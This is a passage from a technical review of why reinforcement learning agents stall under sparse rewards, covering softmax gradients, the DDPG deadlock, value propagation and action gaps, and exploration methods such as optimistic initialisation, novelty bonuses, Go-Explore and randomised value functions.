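How long a plateau lasts can depend very strongly on where the agent starts. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, solve a model in which an agent chooses a series of velocities and earns a reward if they bring it close to a target. Let d be the initial distance between the agent's average endpoint and the target, measured in units of the target's effective size, which includes the agent's exploration noise. When d is large, the learning time is roughly proportional to

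exp(d²/2)/d².

Doubling d from 3 to 6 makes learning about 180,000 times slower. If the agent adjusts its noise to match the remaining distance, learning time grows only with the cube of that distance.

The number of steps in an episode hardly affects the delay in this model, but it is decisive in the chain. The two results are compatible because only the sum of the velocities matters for reaching the target in the model, so a later move can make up for a bad one, and because Vastola and Rajan scale the initial policy so that longer episodes don't start farther from the target. A corridor in which one wrong turn ends the attempt is much more like the chain. Vastola and Rajan also note that an effort penalty can leave the agent stuck at a spurious optimum unless the penalty is small, much as the exit reward does.

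### Why unlikely actions learn slowly

Most policies that choose among a fixed set of actions use a softmax. The network gives each action a score, and the action's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. The gradient for a score is proportional to the action's probability times its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. If an excellent action has a probability of one in a million, its score therefore rises very slowly.

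Agarwal and colleagues prove that softmax policies with a separate score for every state and action converge to the optimum if the gradients are exact, the learning rate is small enough and every state has some chance of being the starting state. They leave open what happens when some states are never starting states.

The corridor suggests that convergence may be of little practical use in that case. With a softmax, θ₁ approaches zero but never reaches it, so the later states keep improving slightly. If all ten probabilities start at 0.5, θ₁ falls to about one in a hundred billion before the later states are good enough for going right to be the better choice. With a learning rate of 1 and exact gradients, the agent needs more than a trillion updates to leave this plateau, which is too many to run in practice.

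Even a single choice among three actions can cause a long delay. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example in which the actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The average reward is about 0.15, so both good actions have a large advantage. But the second-best action is five times as likely as the best, so its score initially rises more than four times as fast. The policy shifts towards the second-best action and takes over 7,000 iterations to move away from it.

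Mei and Osband trace the delay to the worst action, which pulls down the average and so makes the second-best action look good enough for the policy to reinforce. Their remedy gives less weight to actions that are both rare and worse than average. In the limit where those actions have no weight, they prove a bound on the escape time that grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the wrong action's probability and the best action's. The bound also has the combined probability of all the other actions in its denominator, so it is still large if the policy is almost certain of the wrong action. The proof assumes a separate score for each action in each state, and they give a counterexample with shared parameters. In a test with a shared network classifying handwritten digits, their method still recovered from bad starts faster than the standard gradient.

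Having many actions can slow training even if none of the wrong ones earns a reward. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that, with one rewarded action among K and equal initial probabilities, gradient ascent on a softmax can take a number of steps proportional to K to leave the region of poor policies. A goal that requires ten correct left-or-right choices is like one rewarded action among 1,024.

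### How current performance affects what the agent learns next

An agent with several things to learn tends to learn fastest those it can already do fairly well. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) show this in *Ray Interference* with a task in which the agent sees one of several contexts and earns a reward of 1 for choosing the matching action. If J is its success rate in a context, the REINFORCE gradient for that context is proportional to J(1 − J), which is about 25 times smaller at a success rate of 1% than at 50%. In supervised learning, where the agent is told the right answer, the factor is 1 − J, so the signal is strongest where the agent performs worst.

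This becomes more serious when contexts share parameters. In their smallest example, with two contexts and one shared parameter, the first success rate changes at the rate

2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

and the second follows the same formula with J₁ and J₂ swapped. If J₁ is 0.5 and J₂ is 0.1, the first rises at a rate of about 0.10 while the second falls at about 0.006. Learning one context makes the agent worse at the other. By the time the agent has mastered the first and its gradient has faded, the second may have a success rate close to zero, and a long plateau follows. Schaul and colleagues call this ray interference.

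The plateau is near a saddle point, where the slope is zero but some directions still lead upwards, so the agent eventually escapes. With eight contexts, the learning curves looked like staircases, and each plateau took exponentially longer to escape than the last. The plateaus disappeared when each context had its own network, and also when the agent learned from uniformly random actions instead of its own.

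A maze with a near target and a far one could plausibly produce the same pattern, since a network that at first reaches only the near target gets almost no signal about the far one. But the evidence for ray interference in large tasks is weaker. Schaul and colleagues derived it in small one-step problems and only suggest that it may explain plateaus in Atari games. They recommend looking at individual runs, because averaging tends to smooth the plateaus away.

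### Does rewarding randomness help?

A common remedy is to reward the policy for staying random by adding its entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), to the objective with a weight τ. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which adding entropy smoothed the return surface and reduced the number of local optima.

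In the corridor with a single θ, the effect of an entropy bonus depends on how the designer adds it. Suppose the objective is J plus τ times the policy's entropy. Entropy is highest at θ = 0.5, so its slope there is zero and the total slope is still −0.08 for any τ. An agent that starts at 0.5 therefore can't raise θ. With τ = 0.1, θ settles at about 0.27, where the agent reaches the goal roughly twice in a million attempts. The bonus also raises the starting θ the agent needs to learn to reach the goal, from 0.60 to 0.63.

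Other algorithms, including soft actor-critic, treat entropy as a reward on every step. Going right then has an extra benefit, because the episode lasts longer and the agent collects more of this reward. In the corridor, an entropy weight above about 0.041 removes the local optimum. But this works only because the exit ends the episode. If the exit led to a large room where the agent could wander at random, the same bonus would encourage it to leave.

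General results are mixed too. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) explains that, for softmax policies with separate scores, the gap to the optimum normally shrinks like 1/t after t updates, and exponentially with entropy. However, the optimum with entropy is that of the modified objective, and the exponential rate can be very slow. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) notes that the surface remains flat even with entropy, and that no one has proved a polynomial bound on the training time for softmax with entropy. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), entropy makes the optimal policy unique, but unless τ is unreasonably large, it generally doesn't give the objective the concavity that would rule out other local optima.

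Agarwal and colleagues obtain a polynomial bound with a harsher penalty, the log barrier, which grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. Entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of actions, so it does less to keep rare actions from disappearing. But their bound still includes the mismatch coefficient, which is infinite if every episode starts in the same state and the optimal policy visits others. In that case the bound guarantees nothing.

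## Why can an agent that has already found the goal fail to learn from it?

An agent can stall even after reaching the goal many times. In an actor-critic method, either the critic or the actor can fail to learn from those successes, even in a one-dimensional task.

### The DDPG deadlock

In *The Problem with DDPG*, Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019) studied deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the predecessor of TD3. As in TD3, the actor π follows the slope of the critic's q at the one action it outputs. The critic learns q by bootstrapping towards the target

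r + γq(s′, π(s′))

or towards r alone if the episode has ended. The agent explores by adding noise to the actor's output, but neither update takes that noise into account.

The test task, 1D-Toy, is very easy. The agent starts at position 0 on a line and moves up to 0.1 left or right on each step. Any move that takes it below 0 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so any step left from the start succeeds. Otherwise the episode ends after 50 steps.

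With DDPG's usual exploration noise, 94% of runs succeeded. That noise starts each episode at zero and builds up gradually, so some failures might have come from poor exploration. Matheron and colleagues therefore switched to noise that picks a random action on 10% of steps, which gives the agent at least a 5% chance of success on the first step of every episode. About 1% of 10,000 runs still failed after 100,000 training steps. In every failed run, the actor had learned to move right at full speed from every position.

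These agents had plenty of successes to learn from. After each failed episode, they trained on 5,000 transitions from the buffer, and on average about six of these were rewarded. Whether training succeeded depended on how early the first reward came. When the agent found it within 50 steps, which happened in 63% of runs, training always succeeded. The success rate was 96% when the first reward came later, and 87% when the agent found none in the first 1,600 steps.

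The failure develops in four steps:

1. The actor drifts before it has seen any reward. When Matheron and colleagues removed all rewards from the task, the actor still moved quickly to one extreme, always left or always right, presumably by following accidental slopes in the untrained critic.
2. The critic learns the value of the drifted policy. If the actor always moves right, it never earns a reward, so q is 1 for an action that crosses 0 immediately and 0 for every other action. Plotted against the action, q is two flat pieces with a jump between them.
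3. The slope of q at the actor's chosen action, 0.1, is zero, so the actor stops moving.
4. The critic stops changing too. From position 0.15, a step of 0.1 to the left brings the agent within reach of the reward, but the target for that step assumes that the actor will move right next, so it is zero. Every target now equals the current estimate.

Better data can't help a stuck agent, because the targets match the estimates for every possible transition. Matheron and colleagues checked this by letting the optimal policy collect all the data from step 20,000 onwards, and the agents that were already stuck did not recover.

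They also proved that q has this shape in any deterministic task with a sparse reward that ends the episode. Under any fixed policy, good or bad, an action that leads to the goal is worth γᴺ times the reward, where N is a whole number of steps. A small change to the action either leaves N unchanged or makes it jump, so the slope of q is zero wherever it exists. *Acceleration of crystal structure relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this zero slope as a partial explanation for why a reward designed to reduce the number of steps failed to do so.

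The proof assumes a critic that can represent the jump exactly. A neural network usually smooths the jump into a slope, which the actor can follow back to the reward. This is probably why only about 1% of runs failed even though the actor drifted right in about half of them. In one failed run, the critic's value estimates dipped between the actor's choice and the rewarded actions, which left the actor on a local peak.

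### Which algorithms share the problem

TD3 updates its critic much like DDPG does, so it can get stuck too. Q-learning can't get stuck this way, because its target uses the best available next action instead of the actor's choice. Matheron and colleagues imitated Q-learning with a variant called DDPG-argmax, which samples 100 random actions, finds the one with the highest q and trains the actor to copy it. The variant quickly reached 100% success on 1D-Toy, but sampling becomes impractical when actions have many dimensions.

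Soft actor-critic also solved the task quickly. Its actor samples actions from a distribution, and its critic's targets account for that randomness. An agent just to the right of 0 has some chance of crossing on its next step, and that chance falls with distance from 0, so q rises towards the goal. Matheron and colleagues also suggest training the actor to copy any action that turned out better than the critic's estimate, or making the reward dense, though a dense reward can change which policy is optimal.

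It is less clear how much the deadlock matters in larger tasks. Matheron and colleagues tested DDPG and DDPG-argmax on a sparse version of HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot earns a reward only while running above a certain speed. DDPG-argmax did better. They then had a well-trained policy take over for one episode in 20, so the buffer always contained good examples. DDPG improved a lot but still didn't solve the task, while DDPG-argmax did about as well as before. Missing data therefore explained part of DDPG's poor performance, and the actor's update probably explained much of the rest. Matheron and colleagues caution that other known problems with these algorithms could also have contributed.

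An actor can also get stuck when q isn't flat. Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, found that q often has several peaks in tasks such as manipulating objects with a robot hand, and that the actor tends to settle on a low one. They trained several actors to climb simplified versions of q, then chose the proposed action with the highest q. This method found the best action more often.

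### How value spreads back from the goal

Q-learning avoids the deadlock, but it can still learn very slowly from a success, because bootstrapping carries value back only one step per update. Suppose the ball in the maze has reached the target once, after 200 steps, and the buffer holds 100,000 transitions, of which only those 200 lead to the goal.

If each batch contains 256 random transitions, the agent needs about 390 batches on average to draw the one transition that can move the value back another step. The value takes about 78,000 batches to reach the start, even with a table of estimates and a learning rate of 1. Replaying the trip in reverse would take 200 updates. A neural network can be faster than a table because raising the estimate for one position also raises it for nearby positions, but in a maze this can wrongly raise estimates for positions on the other side of a wall.

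The agent can also carry value back several steps at a time, using the n-step target

rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿv(sₜ₊ₙ).

With n = 10, the value needs 20 updates in the right order instead of 200, or about 7,800 batches. But the target reflects whatever the agent did during those ten steps, so if the agent wandered, the target underestimates what a better policy could achieve.

### The action gap

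Once value has reached a distant state, the agent still has to tell which action is better there. The difference in value between the best action and the next best is the action gap. Take a long corridor with a reward of 1 for arriving at the goal, which ends the episode. If the agent is d steps away, a step towards the goal is worth γᵈ⁻¹. A step away costs two extra steps, so it is worth γᵈ⁺¹, and the gap is

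γᵈ⁻¹(1 − γ²).

| Steps to the goal | Gap with γ = 0.99 | Gap with γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.0020 |
| 100 | 0.0074 | 0.0018 |
| 200 | 0.0027 | 0.0016 |
| 500 | 0.00013 | 0.0012 |

Small errors in the estimates can outweigh gaps of this size. Suppose the errors are independent and typically about 0.01, or 1% of the reward. With γ at 0.99, the agent prefers the wrong direction about 10% of the time when it is 10 steps from the goal, 42% at 200 steps and almost 50% at 500. It repeats the same mistake whenever it returns to a state, so it can get stuck moving back and forth between two neighbouring positions. These error rates are probably too high for a real network, where errors for similar actions tend to be similar and partly cancel out when the agent compares them.

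Larger gaps between action values would not fully solve the problem. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) trained agents on a chain of 50 states in which going left was always best. They updated every state and action in turn, so exploration did not affect the results. Agents that stored values in a table learned the right policy for every discount factor γ tested. When neighbouring states shared parameters, performance collapsed below a certain γ, even though the agents could still represent the correct values exactly.

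Multiplying the rewards by 100 made every gap 100 times larger but had no significant effect. Raising all the values by 100, which made the gaps smaller relative to the values, had no significant effect either. The first result is to be expected if the estimates start at zero, because multiplying the rewards in this kind of task then also multiplies every error by 100, so the agent's choices stay the same. The experiment shows that larger rewards aren't a cure, but gaps that are small compared with the errors could still be the problem.

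Van Seijen and colleagues instead blame how much the gap varies between states. In the corridor with γ at 0.99, the gap 10 steps from the goal is about 140 times the gap 500 steps away. They suggest that training on squared error tends to produce errors of similar size in every state, while the small gaps in distant states require much smaller errors. They say this explanation needs more testing.

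Their remedy is to learn the logarithm of the value. In the corridor, the gap then becomes −2 ln γ, which is about 0.02 at every distance when γ is 0.99. In practice they add a small constant before taking the logarithm, so the gap still fades beyond a chosen distance. Learning the logarithm made low values of γ work on the chain. In a test on six Atari games, the best γ was 0.96 with the logarithm and 0.99 without it, but lowering γ as far as 0.5 did not help.

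Removing discounting doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 1, the gap between the values of the two directions in the corridor is 2 at any distance, but the values grow in magnitude with distance, and their errors may grow too. *HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) analyses this case, assuming that errors are proportional to the value. If the typical error is 5%, its formula gives a 44% chance of choosing the wrong direction 200 steps from the goal.

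They propose choosing a nearby subgoal first and then an action that leads to it. Subgoals in opposite directions differ more in value than single steps do, and the agent can judge its next step more accurately when its target is close. With subgoals 14 steps away, the chance of a wrong move in the same example falls to at most about 5%.

### Does more data cure long-horizon failure?

The best evidence suggests that agents trained with standard methods often fail to learn from a goal they have already found. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained agents on up to a billion recorded transitions, about 1,000 times the usual amount. The agents learned offline, from a fixed dataset and without acting in the environment. The four simulated tasks were steering a humanoid through a giant maze, rearranging eight cubes with a robot arm, and solving two sizes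 of a button puzzle.

None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely with the eight cubes. Performance often levelled off well below 100% as the dataset grew. Enlarging one method's networks to 591 million parameters helped on some tasks but didn't solve them. Poor data coverage was probably not the main problem, because data from the same scripts were enough for near-perfect performance in versions with fewer objects.

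Park and colleagues looked for the cause in a simpler task, a combination lock with up to 4,096 states. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared one-step Q-learning with a version that carried value back 64 steps at a time. Both fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step estimates were much further from the true values, so a low training error doesn't show that the values are right. The one-step errors also grew with distance from the goal, because the error in each estimate passed into the target for the next.

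On the four large tasks, bootstrapping over several steps often improved results considerably. Policies that choose subgoals helped too, but on different tasks. Park and colleagues combined the two ideas in a method called SHARSA. Only SHARSA, in one version or another, made real progress on all four tasks, but it didn't master all of them even with a billion transitions.

Bootstrapping over n steps shortens the chain of updates only by a factor of n. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, try to shorten it much more by joining pairs of segments. In a deterministic task, the best value for getting from s to a goal g is γ to the power of the distance, so if w lies on a shortest path,

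v(s, g) = v(s, w) × v(w, g).

If w is always the midpoint, the agent can learn the value of a 200-step path in 8 rounds of joining segments instead of 200 one-step updates. But Transitive RL picks w at random from the recorded path and trains on segments in no particular order, so it may use the value of a short segment before that value is accurate.

DCRL, the method Jeon and Lee (2026) introduce in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, sets the order of training by repeatedly splitting each recorded segment in half and training on the shortest pieces first. It also uses n-step updates to find shortcuts between different recordings. The table gives success rates in percent on the same four tasks and a fifth with four cubes.

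| Task | n-step bootstrapping | SHARSA | Transitive RL | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid maze | 78 | 42 | 79 | 93 |
| Smaller puzzle | 92 | 90 | 97 | 100 |
| Larger puzzle | 53 | 55 | 51 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 21 | 74 | 0 | 37 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 49 | 55 | 45 | 64 |

When Jeon and Lee trained on long segments before short ones, success in the humanoid maze fell from 93% to 18%. This is unusually direct evidence that the order in which value spreads can determine whether an agent learns. However, the method assumes deterministic tasks, because with random outcomes the value of a route is generally not the product of the values of its parts.

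Other methods from 2026 also try to limit the build-up of errors. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) penalises estimates that are inconsistent with each other, however far apart they are on a recorded path, and did better than both one-step and n-step bootstrapping. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (Zheng, Zhan and Yan, 2026) lets the agent learn how far ahead to bootstrap from, which beat fixed distances across 50 tasks. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) reports gains across 100 tasks from training on futures that a learned model predicts. Most of this evidence comes from OGBench, the benchmark suite that also supplied the mazes, cubes and puzzles above, so it is less independent than one might expect from the number of papers.

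The cube results give reason to doubt that long chains of updates are the whole problem. Jeon and Lee point out that the cube tasks take fewer steps than the humanoid maze, yet SHARSA, which uses subgoals, beats their method on both. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) offer a possible explanation in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*. They trained policies on recorded actions, treating states the agent reached later as its goals. At test time, a perfect planner gave the policies only nearby subgoals, but policies trained purely by imitation still performed much worse when their training goals had been further away. Those trained with reinforcement learning were less affected.

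A distant goal may give an agent little information about what to do next. A robot arm can place three cubes in six different orders and finish with the same arrangement, so the arrangement doesn't show which cube the arm picked up first. Zhou and colleagues found that policies trained on distant goals responded less to the goal, even when it was close. They then trained such policies to match how a second policy, trained only on nearby goals, responded to changes in the state. Success with three cubes rose from 4% to 30%, but with four cubes it rose only from 0% to 3%.

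## What can exploration fix, and what does it cost?

The methods compared on the mazes and cubes all learned from recordings made by someone else. An agent that learns from its own attempts has to reach the goal at least once before it can learn from that success, and most agents leave this to chance. A Q-learning agent usually follows the ε-greedy rule, taking a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated return. In continuous tasks, the agent adds noise to the force it has chosen.

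### Why random actions can take exponentially long

Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, call this kind of exploration dithering and use a grid called DeepSea to show how badly it can fail. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid. On every step it drops one row and moves either left or right, so an episode lasts exactly N steps. A chest in the bottom right corner gives a reward of 1, but the agent has to choose right every time to get it. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, so the whole route returns 0.99. Moves left carry no penalty. The action that means "right" varies from cell to cell, so the agent can't learn one rule for the whole grid.

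An agent that acts at random opens the chest with probability 1/2ᴺ, so it needs 2ᴺ episodes on average. That is about 1,000 episodes for N = 10, a million for N = 20 and over a quadrillion for N = 50.

An ε-greedy agent can do even worse, because it learns to go left to avoid the penalty for going right. With ε = 0.1, it goes right only 5% of the time in any cell where it has already received that penalty. In a 10 × 10 grid, once it has been penalised in each of the first nine cells on the route, it opens the chest about once in a trillion episodes.

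Rewarding the agent for actions that immediately teach it something doesn't help either. Once it knows what both actions do in the first cell, going right there incurs a penalty and reveals nothing new until the agent is further down. Osband and colleagues use the term deep exploration for methods that accept several uninformative steps to reach a place where the agent can learn. In DeepSea, an agent that assumes the chest holds treasure goes right wherever it knows how to. It learns the way through at least one more cell in each episode, so for N = 50 it needs at most 50 episodes, and about 25 on average.

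The continuous version of Mountain Car, the underpowered-car task, has a similar trap. In the version Farama maintains, the agent chooses a force a between −1 and 1 and loses 0.1a² of reward on each step. Reaching the flag gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 999 steps. An agent that applies no force gets a return of 0, while one that applies uniformly random forces and misses the flag gets about −33. Until the agent first reaches the flag, using less force improves its return but makes it less likely to get there.

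Random forces also build up speed poorly. Over 100 steps, one-unit pushes in random directions typically add up to only about 10 units, while pushes in the same direction add up to 100. Noise that keeps its direction for many steps therefore suits this task better than noise that changes on every step.

The objective isn't at fault in this case. Using full force for all 999 steps incurs a total penalty of 99.9, so without discounting, reaching the flag is always worthwhile. With γ at 0.99, parking becomes the better choice only if the climb takes more than 239 steps at full force, and a competent driver needs roughly 100.

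### How a penalty on every step makes the search systematic

Changing the reward can remove the exponential delay without changing the algorithm. Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved this for Q-learning in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*. Koenig (1997) sets out the argument in detail in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*. The argument covers the case where actions have fixed outcomes, the learning rate is 1 and the agent always picks the action with the highest estimate.

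If the estimates start at zero and the only reward is 1 at the goal, as in the maze, the estimates don't change until the agent first reaches the goal, so they don't record which actions it has tried. An agent that breaks ties at random wanders at random, and one that uses a fixed rule can loop forever.

Koenig's example is a row of n states in which the agent starts at s₁ and has to reach sₙ. From s₁ it can only go forward. In every later state, one action goes forward and the other resets the agent to s₁. A random walk takes

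3 × 2ⁿ⁻² − 2

steps on average, which is 10 for four states and 786,430 for 20.

If every step instead gives a reward of −1, without discounting, the estimate for an action becomes −1 plus the highest estimate in the next state. The table shows the agent's path through the four-state version, with every tie broken in favour of the reset.

| Step | State | Action | New estimate for that action |
|---|---|---|---|
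| 1 | s₁ | forward | −1 |
| 2 | s₂ | reset | −2 |
| 3 | s₁ | forward | −1 |
| 4 | s₂ | forward | −1 |
| 5 | s₃ | reset | −2 |
| 6 | s₁ | forward | −2 |
| 7 | s₂ | forward | −1 |
| 8 | s₃ | forward, to the goal | −1 |

After step 2, the reset in s₂ has an estimate of −2, while going forward still has its initial estimate of 0. The agent therefore goes forward on its next visit to s₂. Any action it has tried looks worse than one it hasn't, so it tries the untried actions in turn.

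This can't go on for long. If every action leads to a different state, each step lowers the sum of all the estimates, minus the highest estimate in the agent's current state, by exactly 1. This quantity starts at zero, and the goal's value is zero, so the number of steps to the goal equals the sum of the final estimates with the sign reversed. In the table, that is 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 8 steps.

No estimate can fall below its true value, which is minus the number of steps to the goal starting with that action. The sum of these step counts is an upper limit on the length of the search. For the row of states, the limit is (3n² − 5n)/2.

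| States | Random walk, average steps | Q-learning with −1 per step, upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 766 | 125 |
| 20 | 786,430 | 550 |
| 50 | about 8 × 10¹⁴ | 3,625 |

In general, an environment with n states has fewer than n² distinct actions, and no distance is longer than n, so the agent reaches the goal in at most about n³ steps. No algorithm that starts without a map can beat cubic growth in the worst case. *Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) gives a graph on which every such algorithm can need n³/6 − n/6 steps.

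Building a map while exploring does help on other graphs. In one example with 101 states, Q-learning can need at least 62,475 steps. A version that remembers where each action led, and takes the shortest known route to the next untried one, needs at most 3,974 steps but more computation between them.

Koenig's penalty per step helps here because it applies to every action, so it only makes familiar actions look worse than unfamiliar ones. The penalty in DeepSea hurts because it applies only to steps towards the chest, which makes the correct direction look bad.

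### Optimistic initial values

The agent explores just as systematically with a reward of 1 at the goal if its estimates start high enough. Suppose they all start at 1, except at the goal, and γ is 0.9. The first action the agent tries gets no reward and leads to a state valued at 1, so its estimate falls to 0.9, below those of the untried actions. Koenig shows that the agent then makes the same choices as one with a penalty per step. An estimate of γᵏ under the goal reward corresponds to −1 − k under the penalty, and every update preserves this correspondence, so the cubic limit holds for both.

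Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Reward function and initial values* (2006), give a simple rule for telling whether an initial value is optimistic. Let r be the reward for an ordinary step. If every estimate starts at q₀, the first update away from the goal changes one of them to

q₀ + α(1 − γ)[r/(1 − γ) − q₀].

If q₀ is above r/(1 − γ), estimates fall as the agent tries actions, and it explores systematically. If the two are equal, the agent acts at random. If q₀ is lower, familiar actions look better than new ones, and the agent keeps repeating them.

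A starting value of zero is optimistic if it is higher than r/(1 − γ), the discounted return from receiving reward r at every step forever. With γ at 0.99 and a reward of −1 per step, that return is −100, so zero is very optimistic. With a reward only at the goal, r is 0 at every other step, so zero is neutral. If a designer adds 0.1 for every step that a robot stays upright, the return rises to 10 and zero becomes pessimistic.

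Matignon and colleagues tested the rule in a 20 × 20 maze where moves went in the intended direction only 60% of the time. With optimistic initial values, the agent found the goal sooner in the first trials but later took more steps to reach it, because it was still checking other parts of the maze. The researchers didn't plot the pessimistic case because the agent took too long. They also tested a pendulum that has to swing back and forth to get upright, much as the car in Mountain Car has to rock back and forth to get uphill. Raising the initial values from 0 to 0.1 made this difficult task considerably easier.

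The theory is weaker when outcomes are random. If an action leads to a good state half the time, but the agent happens to get the bad one on its first few tries, its estimate of the action's value can fall below the true value. An agent that always picks the highest estimate may then never try the action again, so it needs some further exploration and many samples of each action. In some random tasks, even an optimal policy takes exponentially many steps to reach the goal, so no exploration method could make the search fast.

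With a neural network, the initial optimism may also fade before the agent has acted on it, because an update can lower the estimates for places the agent has never visited. In a table, an update lowers only the estimate for one action in one state. This may partly explain why −1 per step was the slowest reward to learn from on Reacher, although that version of the task was also stricter because the arm had to stop at the target.

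A search that takes n³ steps is practical only if n is small. A robot arm with seven joints, each with 100 distinguishable positions, has 10¹⁴ states. An agent can't visit them all, so it needs a way to estimate which unvisited states resemble the ones it has visited.

### Bonuses for unfamiliar states

A common approach is to add a bonus to the reward for visiting unfamiliar states. The simplest version counts visits, and the agent trains on

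r + β/√N(s),

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s and β sets the size of the bonus. The hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first. Because the bonus is part of the reward, bootstrapping carries its value back to earlier states, and the agent can learn to cross familiar ground to reach something new.

Counting fails when states hardly ever repeat exactly, as with camera images. Bellemare and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with one inferred from a density model, which estimates how probable each observation is. If the model gives an image probability ρ before training on it and ρ′ afterwards, the inferred count is

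ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If the model only tracked frequencies and an image had made up 3 of the first 10 observations, one more viewing would raise its probability from 3/10 to 4/11, and the formula would return 3. If another viewing hardly changes the probability, the image must already be familiar.

Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids the density model. It uses two networks that take the state as input. One has fixed random weights, and the agent trains the other to predict the first network's output on the states the agent visits. The bonus is the prediction error, which shrinks for familiar states and stays large for states unlike any in the training data.

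Both methods depend on what the model treats as similar, and that similarity may have little to do with the task. Osband and colleagues add that the agent's own choices determine the counts, so a density model has no fixed target to learn, unlike a network that estimates the optimal value function. Random noise can also distract the agent. If a television in one corner of a maze shows static, its images never become familiar, and an agent that earns a bonus for unfamiliar images may stop to watch it.

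### Returning to promising states

A bonus for reaching a distant state shrinks with each visit, and the agent may forget how to get there before it has explored what lies beyond. Go-Explore, by Ecoffet and colleagues (2019), deals with this by keeping an archive of the states the agent has reached, with similar states grouped together. The agent picks a promising entry, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then acts at random. It adds any new states to the archive and repeats. In the original version, the agent returned by restoring a saved state of the simulator. The team then trained a policy to imitate the best trajectories under random disturbances, so that it didn't depend on repeating them exactly.

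DeepSea shows how much returning can help. If the agent always goes back to the furthest cell it has reached on the route to the chest and takes one random step, it needs two tries per cell on average, or about 100 tries for N = 50. But it is hard to know which cells in the archive are promising. The agent could no longer reach the chest from most of them, and with a poor selection rule it would return to those cells on most of its tries.

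A physical robot cannot be reset to a saved state, so a later version of Go-Explore trained a policy to travel back to the chosen state. This makes the method more widely applicable, but the agent also has to learn how to get back.

### Acting on a random guess about values

Osband and colleagues propose randomised value functions, which let an agent explore without a bonus or an archive. Before each episode, the agent draws one value function at random from those that are plausible given its data, then acts greedily on it until the episode ends. If the agent knows little about a region, the draws differ widely there, and some value the region highly enough that the agent goes to it.

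The agent must keep the same guess for the whole episode. In DeepSea, suppose it doesn't know whether the chest holds treasure or a bomb worth −1. It guesses treasure in about half of its episodes, and in those it goes right wherever it knows how to, so it needs at most about 2N episodes on average to reach the chest. If it drew a new guess on every step, it would keep switching between heading for the chest and avoiding it on the way down the grid.

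To draw approximate samples, the agent can fit its value function to data with random noise added to the rewards, or train many networks on different resamplings of the data. For tables, Osband and colleagues prove that the total reward lost to learning over L episodes grows no faster than about

H√(SAHL),

with S states, A actions and at most H steps per episode. This is an average over tasks drawn from a particular distribution, and it leaves out constants and logarithms. But it is polynomial, whereas no such guarantee exists for dithering.

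Resampling alone isn't enough before the first success, because if every observed reward is zero, every resample is also all zeros, and all the networks predict that no state is worth visiting. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) confirms that the method needs a prior, which here means random variation that doesn't come from the data. In the paper's experiments on a 20 × 20 DeepSea, an older method with 20 trained networks and 20 fixed random ones needed about 5,200 episodes, compared with roughly a million for random actions. The paper's own method aims for similar behaviour from a single network, which would take much less computation, and the experiments cover grids of up to 50 × 50.

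### Montezuma's Revenge

For several years, the standard test of exploration was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before scoring anything. DeepMind's deep Q-network, which did well on many other Atari games in 2015, scored zero. Bellemare and colleagues' agent explored 15 of the first level's 24 rooms with count-based bonuses and two without them. Random network distillation averaged about 8,000 points in 2018, above the average human score of about 4,750. A year later, Go-Explore averaged over 43,000, and over 650,000 when its designers built knowledge of the game into the archive.

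These scores show that missing data had been the main obstacle. Once agents could find the key and the rooms beyond it, fairly ordinary algorithms could learn from that experience. The scores aren't a fair comparison of exploration methods, though, because Go-Explore could restore saved states while the others had to play from the start.

In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. It trained a family of policies with different discount factors and different weights on the novelty bonus, including a weight of zero, and learned which to use. The game has since lost much of its importance as a test. Recent papers often use tasks whose difficulty is easier to control, such as larger DeepSea grids or simulated robots in increasingly complex mazes.

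### Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization

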